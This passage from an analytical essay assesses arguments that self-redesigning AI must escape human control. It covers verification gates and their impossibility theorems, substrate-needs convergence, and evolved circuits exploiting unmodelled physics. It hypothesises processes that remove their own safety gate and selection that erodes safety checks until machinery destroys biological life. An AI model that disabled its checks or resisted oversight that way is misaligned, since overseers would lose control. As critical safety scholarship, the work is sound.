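A process doesn't always have to stop changing before anyone can certify it. Suppose a program is safe if it always outputs an even number, and the rewriting rule adds 2 to every output. The program's behaviour changes with every rewrite, forever, but if the first version is safe, anyone can prove that all later versions are too. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rule can avoid the impossibility, though the process gives up some capacity for self-improvement.

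The conclusion also does not follow directly from the theorem. The theorem is about deciding, for every program, including those that were unsafe to begin with, whether a rewrite changes its safety status. This may be much easier to decide for programs already known to be safe, which are the ones the conclusion is about.

The paper's own example shows this. A program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule removes its answers to all inputs except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so we can predict the outcome for any program we know is safe. The only undecidable question is whether the program was safe before the change.

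The conclusion does hold for a different rule, under which the new version gives no answer to the first input that the old version answers with 0, or to any later input. A safe program then stays safe only if it never answers 0, and no algorithm can determine this for every safe program. The conclusion therefore depends on the rule and doesn't follow from the paper's assumptions alone.

Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger case against testing. If a checker looks only at a system's answers to a finite set of inputs, the system can answer those well and all others badly, so no number of passed tests can guarantee that it is safe on every input. But the paper then treats every checker that finishes running as one of this kind, although a checker can also read code. If a program's only instruction is to double a whole number, we can tell without testing it that all its answers will be even.

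The paper also argues that a second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. The proof assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, so it would not apply if engineers kept the supervisor fixed. But a fixed supervisor might have trouble keeping up with the process it was checking.

### Small risks over many changes

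If nobody can prove that a change is safe, the gate might make a mistake in judging it. As the earlier arithmetic for a million changes showed, a feature will eventually be lost if every change carries the same small risk, but the total risk stays limited if the risk per change falls quickly enough.

In this table, each change has an independent chance of removing an important feature. The constant risk is 0.1 percent per change. The shrinking risk is 0.1 percent divided by *n*² for the *n*th change, so the tenth change has a risk of 0.001 percent.

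| Changes | Survival with a constant risk | Survival with a shrinking risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.84% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.84% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 99.84% |

With the shrinking risk, the individual changes' chances of failure add up to less than 0.17 percent, however many changes follow. The chance that at least one change fails can't be larger than this sum, even if the failures are not independent.

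A risk can also shrink too slowly to protect the feature forever. If the *n*th change has a risk of 0.1 percent divided by *n*, the sum of the risks grows without limit and the feature will eventually disappear. But it would take more than 10^300 changes for its chance of survival to fall to half. A proof that failure is certain in the long run may therefore matter very little in practice.

### What a lower risk costs

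A stricter gate accepts fewer harmful changes, but it also rejects more good ones. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) calculates how many more for gates that classify changes by certain features, as a spam filter classifies emails. Harmful and harmless changes overlap in these features, so no cutoff separates them perfectly.

Let δ be the chance that the gate accepts a harmful change. Scrivens proves that its chance of accepting a good one is at most

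*C*δ^β,

where *C* and β are constants that depend on how much the two kinds of change overlap, and β is between 0 and 1. As δ approaches zero, so does the chance of accepting anything good.

In the paper's main example, the features of good changes follow one bell curve and those of harmful changes follow another, with centres one standard deviation apart. The gate is set so that it would accept one change on average over the whole run if every proposal were harmful.

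| Proposals | Chance of accepting a harmful change | Chance of accepting a good change | Expected acceptances if all are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 |

A gate that could prove half of the good changes safe would accept 500,000 out of a million and no harmful ones.

If the risk shrinks like 1/*n*^*p*, with *p* greater than 1, the expected number of good changes that a classifying gate accepts is finite even over an endless run, so the process would almost certainly stop improving eventually. Scrivens notes an exception for risks that shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*). The best possible gate may then keep the total risk finite and still accept improvements forever, though they would become very rare.

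The numbers depend heavily on how well the gate can tell the two kinds of change apart. If the centres were three standard deviations apart, the same calculation would give about 40,000 good changes out of a million instead of 87. Scrivens reports distances of less than a tenth of a standard deviation in three physical systems, which would give only one or two. The main theorem also assumes that the overlap stays the same, but people might develop better ways of examining changes as the process went on.

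The paper's alternative is to measure the size of a change. Suppose a robot's controller keeps it at least 2 metres from every obstacle in a given set of situations. If changing the controller's parameters by one unit moves the robot's path by at most half a metre, any change of less than 4 units is safe. A check that accepts only changes below this limit never accepts a harmful one, if both measurements are correct.

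Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and counted a version as safe if a measure of its prediction error stayed below twice the original value. All 50 changes tested inside the permitted distance were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The gate would therefore reject many harmless changes. The result is not a proof, because the permitted distance came from an estimate of the model's sensitivity.

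A process that has to stay within 4 units of its starting point can make endless changes without becoming much different. The figures 500,000 and 87 count accepted changes and don't measure how much each one improves the process. To let the process move further, engineers would have to repeatedly establish a new safe distance around a new starting point. This seems feasible for a gradual redesign, but it would not help with a successor with a completely different structure.

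### Building processes that people can check

Engineers could restrict which programs a process may propose, rather than try to check arbitrary ones. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, suggest starting with components that people have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve that safety. Infinitely many programs can be built this way, so the restriction alone doesn't end the redesign.

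The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), also proposes that every AI should be certain to halt. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has *L* bits, a checker could in principle test all 2^*L* possible inputs and determine whether its answers are acceptable. But with only 100 bits, a computer that tested a billion inputs per second would need about 40 trillion years.

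Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method: checking each answer as the AI gives it. A second program, the judge, examines the answer and replaces it with a harmless default if it is unacceptable. For any AI that always halts, this guarantees that the final answer is acceptable, provided the judge can recognise unacceptable answers. Melo and colleagues admit that writing such a judge is the main difficulty.

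The guarantee can also fail if an AI works in a loop, as most agents do. The sequence of answers may do harm even if each one passes the judge, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita replies, correctly, that checking one machine that halts doesn't guarantee anything about the machine it turns into. But the gate could require every successor to use the same approved components and keep the same counter. These are properties of the successor's text, so Rice's theorem doesn't prevent the gate from checking them.

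The Gödel machine instead requires a proof that each rewrite is useful. Moser and colleagues show that such a requirement must exclude infinitely many real improvements, because no fixed proof system can prove that all of them are useful. It would still allow infinitely many others if the process could find the proofs.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a working system that uses some of these ideas. A computer checks every case in a finite model of the system to verify that no action can bypass the safety check. The developers also feed the checker deliberately broken models to confirm that it can detect faults. The original guarantee still held after six further releases, some of which extended the checks to the system's memory and its self-improvement loop. Because the computer checks only the model, the guarantee depends on how closely the model matches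 the real system. The developers test that match separately.

### What is left of premise 3

As stated, premise 3 is false. If people can state a feature exactly, a gate can guarantee that it survives by accepting only changes proven to preserve it. The theorems show only that no automatic gate can accept every good change and reject every bad one when a process may propose any change. This is not enough to show that people would lose control, because a process could miss many improvements and still be useful.

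The guarantee also requires the gate to stay in place, and a process that can rewrite the gate can remove it. The gate could check changes to itself, but it would then have to rely on proofs that its replacement had not yet produced, which leads back to the Löbian obstacle. It is simpler to put the gate where the process can't change it, but then premise 1 is no longer fully true.

Premise 3 is much more plausible for features that nobody can state exactly. Engineers can specify that a program must halt, or that no action may bypass a check, but they can't yet write down what it means for a process to care about what people want. A check for such a feature has to rely on a proxy, such as a test score, and a change could pass even a perfect check of the proxy while removing the feature. A more defensible premise would be that if the process keeps making large changes, no check now available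 can guarantee that it will keep features people can't state exactly.

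## Whether selection among the parts overrides the design

A gate can check only the changes submitted to it. According to premise 4, a self-redesigning process would also change in ways that nobody proposes, because some of its parts would last longer or spread more widely than others. The premise comes from substrate-needs convergence, an argument by Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist. Remmelt Ellen and Will Petillo, two writers on AI risk, developed and explained the argument.

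In *The Control Problem* (2023), Ellen contrasts substrate-needs convergence with the more familiar idea that an AI will plan to get resources because they help with almost any goal. Substrate-needs convergence concerns what happens to the AI's parts, whatever the AI plans. If a part's effects help parts of that kind persist, that kind becomes more common.

The argument applies only to machinery that needs no people, which Ellen calls fully autonomous AI. Such machinery would have to run its own mines, refineries, power stations and chip factories, which AI had barely changed by 2026. In *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (2025), Ellen does not expect fully autonomous AI within the next few years. He mentions Igor Krawczuk's argument that it may never exist, because the supply chains would cost too much and companies would keep human workers for their adaptability.

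### Petillo's nine steps

Petillo set out the argument in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* as a chain of claims, which run roughly as follows.

1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its surroundings.
2. Machinery that modifies itself therefore has effects that even a superintelligent AI can't foresee.
3. As one such effect, some newly learned or newly built subsystems will promote growth more than the AI intended.
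4. Selection favours these subsystems over the ones that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Holding them back would take more control than any system can have.
6. Over time, they replace the subsystems that serve the original goals.
7. Machines and living things have incompatible physical needs.
8. Self-sustaining machinery has a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever values it started with.

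Premise 4 is that selection favours unchosen features, not that they prevail, so it needs only steps 2 to 4. For selection to override the design, steps 5 and 6 must also hold. Steps 7 to 9 add that people would die as a result. Supporters and critics who discussed the essay agreed that step 5 was the main crux, and Petillo accepts that the conclusion fails without it. He calls step 4 uncontroversial, but it depends on a condition that machines may not meet.

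### How change could build up without a plan

Every part of a machine wears out, so an AI that maintains itself must keep using some parts to make replacements for others. The replacements vary a little, because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform and the software changes as it learns. Variants that happen to last longer, or to cause the machinery to build more of them, become more common.

Suppose an AI runs a thousand factories, each with a program that has learned its own way of ordering spare parts. One program overstates what its factory needs. That factory never runs short, so it produces more than the others, and the AI copies its program to new factories. After enough rounds of copying, most factories order too much, even though the AI never decided to use more metal and the program has no goal of spreading.

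Ellen compares this with toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite that infects rats and alters their brains so that the smell of cat urine attracts them instead of frightening them. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces inside the cat. The rat's far greater intelligence does not protect it. Ellen points out that the analogy is flawed because a variant in an AI need not harm its host. It might help the machinery grow and harm only people. The safety checks people had installed would then be the burden, and selection would tend to remove them.

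Selection can operate on software. In Tierra and Avida, two systems that *Conversable Complexity* (2026) describes, self-replicating programs copy their instructions to their offspring with occasional mutations, and the populations evolve. The experiments in *Computational Life* (2024) began without replicators, but programs that could copy themselves emerged even without random mutation, mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. When the researchers spread the programs out in space, different replicators competed for room.

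These results support step 4, but they come from small worlds with no controller trying to stop the replicators. *Computational Life* also reports that no replicators appeared in one programming language, SUBLEQ. Whether selection starts therefore depends partly on the programming language, which engineers can choose.

### Why one AI would count as a population

Natural selection needs a population. Ellen argues that even a single AI would be one, because it would be made of many parts that store different information and come and go at different rates. This would be true even of an AI that had defeated every rival.

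Ellen also uses the word "code" more broadly than programmers do. In living things, DNA counts as code because it stays stable, has effects, and influences which DNA exists later. He argues that in self-maintaining machinery, a circuit's layout or a sensor's shape also counts as code, because hardware would build the next hardware without people. Firmware, which manufacturers fix into a device, already blurs the line between software and hardware.

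Counted this way, a fully autonomous AI would contain at least quadrillions of variants. Ellen argues that anyone who denies that the AI would evolve must assume that none of these variants ever has the slightest advantage. That assumption would be absurd, but for the AI to evolve, a variant must also pass its advantage on.

Suppose one new chip in 100 has a harmless flaw that doubles its working life. If every replacement comes from the same blueprint, the flawed share of chips in use will rise to about 2 percent and no further, because flawed chips last twice as long. If new chips were instead copied from existing ones, and flawed chips were copied twice as often, the flawed share would pass 90 percent after ten generations.

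Chip factories work from blueprints, but hardware can still pass on some quirks. A badly adjusted machine tool, for example, can make other tools with the same fault. Engineers usually prevent this by checking tools against an outside standard, and a fully autonomous AI could do the same. Ellen shows that hardware can influence later hardware, but not that it would do so faithfully enough for small advantages to add up.

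Programs and learned parameters are different because machines copy them almost perfectly. They are the parts of an AI most likely to evolve, as in the example of the spare parts. They are also much easier than the shape of a pump to compare with a stored original.

### Yudkowsky's conditions and the question of speed

Yudkowsky made a similar point about inheritance in 2007, when he listed what evolution needs in order to build anything complex. Things must replicate and vary in ways that affect how much they replicate. Their copies must inherit those differences accurately over many generations, and each generation must replace a good part of the population. Corporations don't meet these conditions, he argued, because a successful company has no reliable way to pass its character on to new ones.

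He also thought evolution was slow. In a passage that Ellen quotes, he considers a gene that gives its carriers 3 percent more offspring. Such a gene takes an average of 768 generations to spread to everyone in a population of 100,000, and most such genes die out by chance before they get established.

Landry estimates that selection among the parts of self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. If hardware lasts five years, 500 years allow only 100 generations. A variant with a 3 percent advantage would need about 768 generations, or 3,840 years, to spread from one part in 100,000 to nearly all of them. In 100 generations, it would reach only about one in 5,000. To reach half of all parts in that time, it would need an advantage of about 12 percent.

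Ellen objects that Yudkowsky pictured random mutations passing from parent to child. An AI's learning would produce variants that are far from random, and software can move between existing machines in milliseconds. If a program copied itself daily, 768 generations would take about two years. Ellen also denies that any variant has a fixed advantage. The gene behind sickle cell disease, for example, protects people where malaria is common and only harms them elsewhere. This last point also weakens his own objection, because a variant that keeps switching between helping and harming may never spread far.

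Ellen admits that calculating the rate is beyond him. Landry and Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has studied the argument, planned to work on the calculations at a workshop but discussed other things instead.

In his one extrapolation, Ellen writes that technology's use of energy has followed an exponential curve for about 1,000 years, and that if this continues, waste heat will make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in less than 400 years. That would take roughly 100,000 times today's energy use, or growth of about 2.9 percent a year for four centuries. If energy use had grown that fast for the past 1,000 years, all of humanity would have used less than ten watts in the year 1026, about a tenth of what one human body uses. The extrapolation would also apply to an economy without AI, so it is not evidence about selection among parts.

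### How much control is enough

Step 5 compares the control an AI would need with the control it could have. Petillo leaves out the proof and offers an intuition. We can predict the pressure of a gas without following its atoms, because their movements average out. Three bodies orbiting one another are easy to simulate, but a tiny error in their starting positions grows until the prediction is useless. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI can't foresee what its own parts will lead to.

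According to Ellen, a controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with its goal, and correct the difference. Each step is imperfect, since sensors miss most events, models leave things out, and corrections come late. Ellen argues that these gaps multiply, while selection works on every physical effect of every part, including effects the controller missed. The controller would also have to be a fully autonomous AI, or part of one, which leads to the same endless chain of supervisors that Gumbau Mezquita described.

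This makes it plausible that control would be incomplete, but a thermostat's control is incomplete too. Ellen would accept imperfect control if it reliably guaranteed that the chance of human extinction would stay acceptably low for about 500 years.

How much control that takes depends on how fast the variants spread. Suppose a variant multiplies by 1 + *s* in each generation, and the controller then finds and removes a fraction *d* of its copies. The variant spreads only if

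(1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) > 1.

A controller can stop a slowly spreading variant even if it misses most of the copies. If the variant's growth advantage *s* is 3 percent per generation, removing about 3 percent of the copies each generation is enough. Even if the variant doubles every generation, the controller has to remove only half.

Ellen's best reply is that the controller will miss some kinds of variant more than others. If it removes every kind it can recognise, the kinds it can't recognise will remain and multiply, much as resistant bacteria do after antibiotics. For those kinds, *d* is zero, so any advantage is enough for them to spread.

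For step 5 to hold, though, such variants would have to stay uncorrected until they had made the Earth uninhabitable. An AI that cared about people could easily overlook a single part, but it could still measure the air and shut down factories until the air improved, even without knowing which variant was responsible. Control could fail if the AI noticed too late or if selection had already changed what it cares about, but step 5 claims that control must fail.

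### The missing proof

A reader asked for a link to the proof of step 5 but didn't get one. The reply compared the argument with Gödel's theorem, whose proof also used unfamiliar methods, and said there was no point in moving on to the formal reasoning until people understood the argument's overall shape. Although new methods can take years to win acceptance, nobody else can tell whether the proof is valid until Landry's defenders publish it.

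A call for volunteers on a project that Ellen led, *formalize the hashiness model of agi uncontainability*, acknowledges that no theorem in mathematical notation existed. Landry had written his reasoning in a mix of computer programs and his own analytical language, which other researchers could not easily check. Explaining the central model to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation.

"Hashiness" is how thoroughly a function scrambles its input. Doubling a number is not hashy at all. A cryptographic hash function is as hashy as possible, because changing one character of the input changes the output beyond recognition, and the only way to learn the output is to run the function. Sandberg proposed a simplified model in which the AI is a function of binary digits with a certain size and hashiness, and the question is when a second system could keep the AI's outputs within a desired set.

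The project aimed to finish at least one paper by April, covering only the claim that people can't contain the AI's effects. It left for later the claim that those effects converge on killing people. In June 2025, Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop* invited Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy to Louisville, partly to formalise the subject. *Limits to Control*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, still lists impossibility theorems among the things the field hopes to discover. No published proof of step 5 seems to have appeared since.

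A theorem about hashy functions would also have to apply to real machines. Ellen accepts that most programs are only partly hashy, so people can predict some of their behaviour, but argues that an AI predictable enough to control would probably be too rigid to run an economy by itself. If so, people could still choose the more rigid machine, which might do a great deal of useful work.

### Copies and majority votes

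Engineers can already stop some kinds of drift by keeping several copies of the data, comparing them regularly, and overwriting any copy that differs from the majority.

Suppose a process keeps three copies of its program, and each copy of a given bit has a one in a million chance of flipping between checks. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies flip. The chance that both copies in a particular pair flip is a millionth of a millionth, or one in a trillion. There are three pairs, so the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. The chance that all three flip is too small to matter.

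The next table assumes a program of 10 billion bits and one check a day for 500 years.

| Copies | Chance of a wrong bit at each check | Expected wrong bits in 500 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | 1.8 billion |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 5,500 |
| 5 | 1 in 10^17 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3.5 in 10^23 | 0.00000006 |

Storing seven copies instead of three takes slightly more than twice the space and cuts the errors by a factor of nearly 100 billion. Random damage to stored programs therefore doesn't prevent a design from being preserved for centuries.

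The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If one flip in a thousand struck all the copies at once, perhaps because they shared a faulty power supply, the chance of a wrong bit would be at least one in a billion. That is over 300 times the chance calculated for three independent copies, and adding more copies would not reduce it.

Voting also can't catch a change that the process has accepted. The process installs each accepted version of its program in every copy, so the vote then protects that version, including any mistakes in it. The program that ordered too many spare parts would pass every vote. Only a gate could have stopped it, and only if the gate detected the fault.

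Ellen stresses this difference between damage and bad judgement. A flipped bit is wrong because it differs from the original. But a program that blocks the word "kill" has to judge whether a sentence is about a murder, a film or a proposed law, and it has no original to check that judgement against. A neural network may work correctly until it receives one particular input. In an economy of machines, the error may lie in how thousands of sound parts interact. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ellen complains that people who trust "super good error correction code" overlook these higher levels.

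Voting also can't detect a variation that no program records, such as an unusual bend in a factory's pipes. Inspectors could measure the pipes, but only if they knew the bend mattered.

Extra copies can do harm if they operate separately. *Survival Strategies* (2008) shows that indefinite survival is feasible with many independent copies, if the survival of any one counts as success. It is harder for a single system that modifies itself, which must keep improving its chances without accidentally destroying itself. But if the aim is to keep every copy harmless, a single failure may defeat it. Small risks then add up over many copies, as they do over many changes. The copies would need to watch and restrain one another, as they do in a vote.

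### An incompetent superintelligence?

One critic said Petillo's essay assumes "an incompetent superintelligence" that fails at its own goals because it puts too little effort into monitoring its parts. Petillo replied that such an AI would be incompetent only in the sense that nobody can do the impossible, so more effort would not help. This answers the criticism well if step 5 is true, but gives no reason to believe that it is.

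Another critic pointed out that people, despite their limitations, run very complicated systems that hardly ever fail. They add backups and avoid working at the edge of what they can manage, so small errors cancel out. The critic argued that a more intelligent operator should do better still. Defenders of the argument answered that aircraft software stays the same during a flight, while a self-redesigning process keeps changing. They added that a Boeing aircraft lost a door in flight even though two fatal crashes had already led to stricter controls.

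The Boeing case shows that controls fail, but not that failures accumulate. After an accident, inspectors can check the same part on every similar aircraft. Petillo's stronger reply is that human industry has a safeguard machines would lack. People depend on the living world, so damage to it eventually hurts them and gives them a reason to stop. Self-sufficient machinery could poison the air and keep working. That leaves the AI's own goals as the only safeguard, which is a good reason to worry about whether they last.

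A third critic suggested that an AI that cared about people would understand all this and shut itself down. Petillo thinks this could work in a laboratory, but that once the AI had spread across the world, shutting down might make matters worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would remain.

### Porter's cows

Mitchell Porter, another critic, wrote in the discussion of *The Control Problem* that the argument describes a plausible danger but that its claim of logical necessity weakens it. Machines need different conditions from people, but they could meet those needs elsewhere in the solar system. Porter accepted that the pressure from physical needs is real but saw no proof that it must outweigh every opposing pressure, such as a culture of restraint or a set of safeguards that would all have to fail at once.

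He gave India's sacred cows as an example of lasting restraint. Hindus who ate them might have gained by it, yet the taboo has survived. Ellen answered that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, while human evolution takes millions of years. He added that cows need nearly the same environment as people and give them milk, and that some people in India do slaughter cows. He argued that almost every machine in a population would have to show restraint, because even a few that didn't could keep growing.

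The point about time is weak, because four thousand years is about 160 human generations, while Landry's 500 years is only 100 generations of five-year hardware. The point about exceptions is better, though it assumes that the restrained majority would let the others grow. Societies usually punish people who break their taboos, and machines could do the same.

Ellen's example of incompatible needs also supports Porter more than it supports logical necessity. Making chips involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, which would kill anyone inside the furnace, but people live safely near these furnaces. Ellen replies that temperature is a misleadingly easy case, because machines have countless other needs that no controller could keep track of. But he does not show that meeting those needs requires changing the whole planet.

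He did tell Porter that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That seems right, and it would also be enough to conclude that humans cannot control the process, in the weaker sense of "cannot". But whether control is practically impossible depends on how quickly harmful variants appear, how faithfully they pass on their advantage, and how quickly a controller removes them. No one has estimated these for self-maintaining machinery. Premise 4 is plausible about which features selection would favour, but it remains a conjecture that those features would override the design.

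### Competition between separate AIs

Dan Hendrycks, another researcher on AI risk, reached a related conclusion in 2023 from more ordinary assumptions. According to Ellen's summary, he argued that a population of autonomous AI agents would evolve if the agents varied, they kept their traits over time, and some traits helped them spread. He expected selection to favour selfish agents.

Companies already develop different AI systems, keep the ones that perform well, and build new versions from them, so this argument does not depend on machines running their own mines. If a ruthless system wins more business than a scrupulous one, customers will buy more copies of it. People make those copies, which preserve the system's traits far more accurately than a factory reproduces the quirks of a chip.

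Ellen thinks Hendrycks is roughly right but stops his analysis at the wrong level, since selection would also act on the parts inside each AI, even if one AI defeated all the others. But a single AI would have a controller with authority over all its parts, and nobody has that authority over rival companies. Hendrycks therefore recommends designing agents with better motives, restricting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation, which would change the traits that selection favours. Without such institutions, selection could shape a group of competing self-redesigning processes even if each kept perfect control of its own parts.

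## Whether an optimising process finds every route open to it

Premises 1 to 4 are about how a process might lose its purpose. According to premise 5, a process that keeps its purpose will find radically different routes to its objective, which its makers neither used nor foresaw. A bolder version is that a powerful enough optimiser will find every route. Good experimental evidence supports the first claim, but the second is much harder to defend.

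### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how much an optimiser achieves in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes from best to worst, and count those at least as good as the one the optimiser reached. Its optimisation power, in bits, is

log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good).

If only one outcome in a million is at least as good as the one the optimiser reached, it has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Each further bit halves that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives a smaller example, in which reaching the second best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

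*How to measure optimisation power* objects that this number measures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. A design ten thousand bits harder to find than a human one may be only slightly better.

The number also doesn't measure how many routes the optimiser has missed. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible designs and an optimiser exerts 20 bits of optimisation. Over a million billion billion designs are at least as good as the one it found, and the optimiser may not have looked at any of the others.

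### A circuit that nobody designed

Some of the best evidence for premise 5 comes from electronics. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a circuit that had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock or some timing components. Thompson allowed only a 10-by-10 corner of cells on an FPGA, the kind of rearrangeable chip that Redwood's prototype runs on. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

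Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that scores candidate designs and breeds new ones from the best.

1. The program generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string was a complete configuration for the 100 cells.
2. It loaded each string into the real chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones.
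3. It kept the best string and bred 49 others, favouring high-scoring parents and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.
4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The best of the first 50 circuits produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit's behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

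To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every wired path that led to the output. About half the cells had no such path, so in theory they could not affect the result. He then fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could at constant values without making the circuit perform worse. The circuit needed only 32 cells, but some of these had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of them severely damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

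*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. The evolutionary algorithm could connect ten transistors through programmable switches, and 10 of its 20 runs produced a working oscillator.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed regular enough during the two-millisecond test. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. The scoring rule rewarded any strong output, even noise, because random circuits almost never oscillate, so the rule had to reward some other kind of progress at first.

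### What a designer's model leaves out

Thompson explains that engineers don't design circuits like these because nobody can solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Instead, engineers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts may interact. They treat a logic gate as a device that outputs 0 or 1, although it is a group of transistors with many voltages in between. Thompson's algorithm had no such model and kept any change that improved the measured score, whatever the physical reason.

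A process that can alter its own hardware could exploit physical effects in the same way, if it tested new designs physically. This would also make the hardware harder to check. Someone who reviewed Thompson's circuit using only the wiring diagram would have approved removing cells it needed. Layzell's oscillators failed to oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation can hardly ever produce a new kind of sensor, because the programmer must specify in advance which signals can affect the device.

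In 1958, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask built a device that grew its own material structure. He put electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution, where iron threads formed along the paths of strongest current and dissolved where no current flowed. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current but did not specify what shape the threads should take. In about half a day, he trained the device to distinguish a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100.

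Routes like these tend to be fragile. Thompson's circuit worked over a range of about 10 degrees Celsius, and its score fell by about 7 percent when he moved it to another part of the same chip. Replacing the transistors in one of Layzell's oscillators with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by up to 30 percent. Such designs would be of little use in a process that needed millions of working chips. Thompson suggested scoring each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, which should favour effects that all the chips share.

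*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolutionary algorithms surprised them. In one, an algorithm searched for the fastest way for a simulated six-legged robot to walk, for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The researchers assumed that the robot couldn't walk if no foot ever touched the ground, but the algorithm found that it could flip onto its back and walk on its elbows.

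The collection can't show how often a search finds unexpected routes. Lehman and colleagues selected the stories from 90 submissions, and people don't submit stories about routes that a search missed, because usually nobody knows those routes exist.

### Where searches get stuck

Thompson's algorithm tested at most 250,000 circuits out of about 10⁵⁴² possible ones, so it can't have found every route. It succeeded because small changes to a circuit often made small improvements to the score. An earlier scoring rule, which only checked whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed because it didn't reward partial progress. Thompson also had to adjust the later rule because it slightly favoured circuits that just copied the input, which he called "an inescapable local optimum".

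A local optimum is an option that scores higher than all its neighbours but not necessarily higher than every other option.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

A hill-climbing program checks the settings on either side of its current one and moves to the better of the two if that improves the score. If the program starts at setting 1, it climbs to setting 4 and stops with a score of 6. The best score is 9, at setting 9, but to get there the program would have to pass through lower scores of 4, 2 and 3. The program gets stuck at setting 4 from any start between 1 and 6.

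Restarting at random is a simple remedy. With five random starts, the program has a 92 percent chance of reaching the higher peak at least once. But if a machine has 20 such dials, a random start is on the right side of all 20 valleys only about once in 91 million tries. If the dials affect the score separately, the program can adjust them one at a time, but if they interact, this may not work.

Evolutionary algorithms also make random changes, so in theory they can reach any design. De Jong points out in *Genetic Algorithms Are NOT Function Optimizers* that this guarantee may have no practical value. Once the population has moved to the wrong region, the chance of jumping to the best design can be less than one in 10 billion.

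### Targets that mislead

Rewarding a search for getting closer to its target can prevent it from reaching that target. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested this with images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors choose the pictures they like from a small set and the software breeds new pictures from them.

Woolley and Stanley used each of six Picbreeder images as a target for the same algorithm. A program replaced the visitors and scored candidates by how closely they resembled the target. Each run had 150 candidates per generation, ten times as many as on the website, and could continue for up to 30,000 generations.

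| Target image | Generations to the original discovery | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The skull's ancestors had looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors chose those images because they liked them, but a program searching for a skull would reject them. Computer scientists call an objective deceptive if pursuing it leads a search away from the steps it needs. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have made the problem worse, because it would have penalised those ancestors more heavily.

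The program had a somewhat harder task than the visitors, since it had to reproduce a particular picture while they could stop at any picture they liked. Woolley and Stanley think that a person trying to breed the skull again from scratch would also find it virtually impossible. An objective such as faster code is also less strict than an exact picture, because any program that runs faster counts as progress. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the claim that an optimising process finds every route open to it, but weaker evidence against the claim that it finds some unexpected ones.

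Searches can also avoid deception by ignoring the objective for a while. Woolley and Stanley discuss novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In mazes where the direct path towards the exit is a dead end, novelty search found a solution more often and more quickly than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive of older, lower-scoring agents served a similar purpose.

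### No free lunch

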